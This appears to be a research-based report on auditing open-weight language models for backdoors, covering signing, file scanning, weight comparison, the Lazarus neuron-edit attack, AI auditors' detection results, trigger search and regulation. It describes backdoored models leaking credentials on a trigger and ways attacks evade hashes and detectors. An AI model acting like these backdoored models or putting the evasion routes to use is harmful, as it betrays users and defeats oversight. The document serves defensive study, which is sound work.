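The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. The 2025 edition lists backdoor poisoning as a separate class of attack. It also covers the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated and the hashes they suggested as a defence. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a similar catalogue called ATLAS, which includes PoisonGPT as a case study. These catalogues help an auditor decide which attacks to consider, but they set no pass mark,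 so two auditors who both tick "backdoor poisoning" may have done very different amounts of work.

Findings reach auditors faster through scanner updates. After JFrog reported three ways to bypass the scanner Picklescan, anyone who installed version 0.0.31 had the fix, even if they didn't know about the report.

Test suites are a less promising route. A fixed set of prompts would reveal a backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger, and an attacker can run a public suite before uploading a model. Li, Huang and colleagues turned eight published attack strategies into shared tests in BackdoorLLM, but those tests compare attacks and defences and don't judge a downloaded model. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a model assessment suite it developed with Microsoft and other companies. The description in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop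 New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) covers shared risk definitions, evaluations and further training to reduce risks, but doesn't mention backdoors.

Microsoft published its Lazarus attack in November 2026 along with guidance on comparing every checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's weights, with the model it came from. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, the company is also building defences into Foundry, its platform for AI models. These include checks on a model's origin, a rule that admits only trusted publishers, and automatic analysis of weights. Microsoft had already said in February that it was extending its Secure Development Lifecycle, its rules for building secure software, to cover data poisoning, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

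### A model to audit

Suppose a company wants to use an open-weight model as a programming agent that will read the company's source code and run commands. A small publisher has uploaded the model to a public site and describes it as a fine-tuned version of a well-known base model with 8 billion weights. The auditor has the model's files and can download the base model, but has no access to the training data.

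Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics card. When they ran the model in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a programming agent, it disclosed project credentials once the trigger appeared.

| Step of the audit | Finding that motivates it | Access needed |
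|---|---|---|
| Check the origin and signature | PoisonGPT, uploaded under a misspelled name | Files and the publisher's signature |
| Scan the files for code | Reverse shells in pickle files, instructions in chat templates | Files |
| Compare the weights with the base | Lazarus | Weights of both models |
| Search for triggers | Backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples | Weights, and a computer that can run the model |
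| Test behaviour | ProjectDiscovery's model, DeepSeek-R1's code | Queries only |

The auditor doesn't have to run the model until the search for triggers, so the cheaper and safer checks come first.

### Origin and signature

In joint guidance on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior." The usual tool for establishing provenance is a cryptographic signature. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes how signing should work in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

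The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. The auditor decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. One mismatch is enough to reject the model. One manifest covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), because separate signatures could let files from different versions get mixed up.

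The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends a final check just before the model is loaded into memory, which would catch tampering in the company's own storage.

In the example, the base model's signature is no longer valid for the downloaded weights, because fine-tuning changed them. The publisher has to sign the new version and should add a signed statement of which base model it used and how it trained the new version. The auditor can check that the publisher made this statement but can't tell from the signature whether it is true.

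A valid signature would show that nobody, including the hosting site, had altered the files since the publisher signed them. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted or picked up from poisoned data. It also wouldn't stop a look-alike account, since the owner of "EleuterAI" could have signed PoisonGPT under that name. The auditor has to establish the publisher's real identity another way.

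If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk, so that the managers who approve the model know the signature is missing.

Das (2026), a researcher at RUDRA Cybersecurity, claims to have built a backdoor that passes even a byte-for-byte comparison of hashes. The backdoor is 136 kilobytes of new weights inserted between two layers of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco model for security work. Das reported it to Cisco and described it in the abstract of a conference talk.

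The claim is puzzling, because adding weights to a file changes its hash. It could still be true if the new weights are in a separate file that the check ignores, or if the attacker computes and signs the hashes after making the change. An auditor can catch the separate file by rejecting any file not listed in the manifest. Das suggests recording a hash of the model's structure when it arrives, in addition to signing and monitoring.

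### Scanning the files

The auditor should scan the files on an isolated machine before loading anything. Microsoft treats this as ordinary malware scanning and offers it for high-visibility models in Foundry. Those may not include models from small publishers.

A scan should find known malicious code in pickle files, but nullifAI and the Picklescan flaws are good reasons not to rely on it. Researchers at F5 Labs also warned against treating a repository's own scanning as a guarantee. A company can avoid much of the problem by refusing pickle files altogether, which the Coalition for Secure AI gives as an example of a deployment policy rule. Requiring a signature wouldn't help, because an attacker can sign a malicious pickle file as easily as a clean one.

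The chat template needs a separate check. It is short and readable, so the auditor can compare it line by line with the base model's template and ask the publisher to explain any difference. This comparison would have exposed the malicious templates that Düzgün found. However, inspecting code or templates cannot reveal behavior trained into the weights.

### Checking the declared base

Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model is useful only if the publisher has named the correct base model. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company trains it further. They work for Cisco and VAIL, which each developed one of the two methods in the study.

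Cisco's tool compares models by measuring their weights. VAIL runs each model on fixed input and turns the outputs into a fingerprint. The researchers applied both to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA has documented that some of these come from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own base models.

For each Nemotron model $r$ in a group $R$, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and measured the share $q_r$ that belonged to the Qwen family. They then divided the average share by $b$, the share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue:

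$$E=\frac{1}{b\,|R|}\sum_{r\in R}q_r .$$

If ancestry made no difference, we would expect $E$ to be 1. With VAIL's method, Qwen models made up 28.1% of the neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotron models and 14.9% of the catalogue, so $E$, the ratio of the two, was 1.89. Qwen models made up only 3.9% of the neighbours of the Llama-based models. Cisco's method put the two groups in the same order.

Similar fingerprints are decent evidence of shared ancestry for groups of models but weak evidence for any one model, since most neighbours of the Qwen-based models were not Qwen models. Models can also be similar for reasons other than ancestry. Qwen models made up 20.4% of the neighbours of the Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights, which is above the catalogue average, and NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a fingerprint as a clue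 to a model's ancestry, not proof of it.

The auditor in the example has an easier task, because the publisher has named one specific parent. The weights of a normal fine-tuned model stay close to the corresponding weights of its parent, while those of an unrelated model of the same shape do not. If nearly every weight is very different, either the publisher named the wrong parent or somebody rearranged the neurons, which is a known way to defeat weight comparisons. Either would be a reason to stop and ask questions.

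### Many small changes or a few large ones

Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security. The comparison can reveal a Lazarus edit because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights in a different pattern.

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so almost all of them usually change slightly. A Lazarus attacker has to replace the weights of a few nearly inactive neurons with weights strong enough to outweigh the rest of the network.

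An auditor can measure this by calculating the relative change in the weights $w_i$ of each neuron $i$:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert w_i^{\text{suspect}}-w_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert w_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}.$$

In an invented example, a layer has 12,000 neurons with weights of similar overall size, and fine-tuning changes each neuron by 1%. The squares of these changes add up to $12{,}000\times0.01^2=1.2$. An attacker then rewrites seven neurons, giving each a relative change $r_i$ of about 1, which adds 7 to the total. These seven neurons now account for about 85% of the total squared change and would stand out on a plot of $r_i$. This is why a few large edits remain visible even if the model has also been fine-tuned.

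The auditor should first list the parts of both models and look for any that exist in only one. Das's extra layer has no counterpart in the base model, so a program that compared only matching parts would skip it. At two bytes per weight, the whole model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so nobody would notice another 136 kilobytes from the file size.

The comparison is much less useful against a backdoor planted through poisoned fine-tuning data, as ProjectDiscovery's may have been. Such a backdoor can be spread over the same small changes as the legitimate training, and the publisher in the example can plausibly explain those changes. The methods of Khilar and of Petrowitsch and colleagues are meant to put the changes into words, with the limits already described. A backdoor already in the base model produces no difference.

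### When no base model is available

Microsoft's paper on Lazarus, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), gives the error rates for AI auditors that Kevin Kirkwood found missing from the company's article. (It also reports that on Nemotron-Terminal-8B the refined attack predicted the full command in at least 98.6% of recorded test cases with the trigger, with no false triggers.)

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, without the original weights or any hint about the attack. Each had up to two hours to inspect the weights, run the model and answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The test covered 114 models with a Lazarus edit and 103 unedited public ones.

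| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Unedited models flagged | Unedited models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 47 | 2 | 96 |

The remaining audits ended without a decision. Astra raised few false alarms but never called a model clean, so it would be no use to a company that needs a pass. Opus gave 143 "clean" verdicts, but 47 of them were wrong.

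The researchers also turned the agents' reasoning into a simple detector. Each neuron in the layer they examined has two sets of incoming weights, $g_n$ and $u_n$, which determine what activates it, and a set of outgoing weights, $d_n$, which determines its effect. One of the detector's five measures adds up their sizes on a logarithmic scale:

$$s_n=\log\lVert g_n\rVert+\log\lVert u_n\rVert+\log\lVert d_n\rVert .$$

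A neuron is suspicious if its total is unusually high or low for its layer. With all five measures, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones. At those rates, if one model in a thousand had such an edit, fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would actually have one.

Even these rates probably overstate the detector's performance. All 114 edited models were variants of three base models, and most differed from one another only in the settings of the attack. The researchers split them at random between training and testing, so the detector was tested on models very similar to those it was trained on. It also checks only the last layer of a particular type, where Lazarus makes its changes, so an attacker who knew this could edit a different layer. The direct comparison is a better test for the programming agent, because its base model is available.

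### Searching for triggers

The auditor can next run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's weights. The example model's size is within the range that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, but the company is more worried about insecure code and stolen credentials. Little evidence supports the scanner's test for insecure code. The auditor would have to write a new test for credential theft, perhaps by putting fake passwords in a project and checking whether any candidate phrase makes the agent send them somewhere.

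The scanner may find nothing in a Lazarus model, since a handful of rewritten neurons can hold few memorised examples. Microsoft says the scanner can also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove later that a model is theirs, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Testing behaviour

The last step needs only queries, so it is the only one of the five that auditors can use on a model offered purely as an online service. The auditor should run the model inside the agent software the company will use, because a tool's error message or a project's layout may trigger a backdoor. An isolated machine with fake credentials lets the auditor see what the agent would do without exposing real systems or credentials.

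ProjectDiscovery's model and CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest different tests. A model that steals credentials, like ProjectDiscovery's, might react to one exact phrase, while DeepSeek-R1 seemed to write worse code when the prompt mentioned certain political subjects. An auditor can vary the customer's name, the country and the date, provoke common errors, and give the base model the same tasks for comparison.

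Behavioral tests catch faults that appear often or under conditions the auditor thinks of, but they miss almost any trigger that is both rare and arbitrary. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that no amount of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves.

A model that passes all five steps can therefore still have a backdoor. ITPro reports that Microsoft wants sites that host other people's models to state this publicly. Microsoft also advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in a sandbox, restrict outgoing network traffic and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. Blocking outgoing traffic would probably have done more to stop ProjectDiscovery's credential-stealing backdoor than running another thousand test prompts.

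The audit also goes out of date. Each new version from the publisher needs the same checks, and so does any version the company fine-tunes itself, because some backdoors stay dormant until fine-tuning. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for changes to the repository and for newly reported flaws. They also favour controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters on the model's input. If somebody publishes a trigger phrase, a filter can block it the same day, long before anyone releases repaired weights.

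### Government evaluations

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan directs the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess the risks of using adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that September. Agents using the most secure of the three were, on average, 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims on political subjects.

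These weaknesses are serious for a company choosing a programming agent, but they show how easily outsiders can misuse a model, not whether anyone planted a trigger in it. The test closest to CrowdStrike's concern would check the security of the code the model writes after politically sensitive prompts, rather than its answers to political questions.

The government's larger effort on backdoors, the TrojAI programme, tested detectors thoroughly, but on models that NIST had trained for the purpose rather than on models that companies were using.

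### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). The article doesn't use the word "backdoor", but a backdoor planted in either way would fall under it. A Lazarus edit to a finished model fits those terms less clearly, but the article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its output, which probably covers such an edit.

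Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A programming agent would not normally be on the list. Providers assess their own compliance for most listed uses, so the Act doesn't guarantee that an outsider will examine the weights.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Independence would help when a developer has reasons not to search thoroughly for backdoors, but the scope of the audit matters just as much. An audit that checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety plan could pass a company whose plan never mentioned backdoors.
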